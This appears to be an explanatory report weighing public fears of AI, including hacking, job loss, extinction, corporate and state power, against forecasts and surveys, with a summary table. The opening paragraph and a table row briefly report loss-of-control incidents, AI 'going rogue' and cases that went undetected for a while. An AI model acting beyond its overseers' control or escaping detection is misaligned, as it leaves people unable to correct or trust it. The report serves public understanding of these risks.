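The public's fear of hacking is easy to defend because misuse already causes measurable losses. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025, and the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. However, Epoch AI found the evidence for Mythos's skill at *finding* flaws unclear. People seem to worry too little about smaller forms of loss of control. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that before the incidents of 2026, only 27% of respondents to Anthropic's survey were worried about AI going rogue, fewer than for any other harm in the survey.

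Fears about jobs rest largely on forecasts. Most Anthropic staff expect US unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expect about 8% or less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. The rate was 4.2% at the time of the report. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that Claude users whose work AI speeds up most are also more worried about losing their jobs.

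There is less evidence on whether people fear the companies' own power too much. The median expert on the institute's panel sees roughly a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. That forecast is about governments, so it helps little with judging fears about companies.

| Object of fear | Evidence that perception runs high | Evidence that it runs low | Best reading |
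|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Tests often leave out active defenders and don't measure how much AI adds to existing tools | The public gives a major AI disaster half the chance that superforecasters do; experts expect cybercrime losses to at least double | About right on hacking, probably low on large accidents and attacks |
| Loss of control without mass death | The published cases did little lasting damage | OpenAI's 19 cases, several found late; rogue AI ranked last among personal worries in 2025 | Low |
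| Human extinction | 27% of voters call it likely, while the median expert gives at most 10% by 2100 | Some leaders dismiss it entirely; forecasts of AI progress have been too slow | High among people who expect it, low among people who rule it out |
| Job loss | No effect on overall employment by the end of 2025 | Falling demand for some early-career workers; Anthropic staff expect much higher unemployment than the public does | Direction about right, size unknown |
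| The companies' power | Governments can still block models and exclude a developer from contracts | Governments rarely assess this danger | Too little evidence to say |
| A rival state's AI | Nuclear retaliation still protects the major powers; tests found DeepSeek weaker than its reputation | Chinese models are only months behind at hacking; an American order cut off allied users overnight | High where people fear for a major power's survival, about right on competition and dependence |
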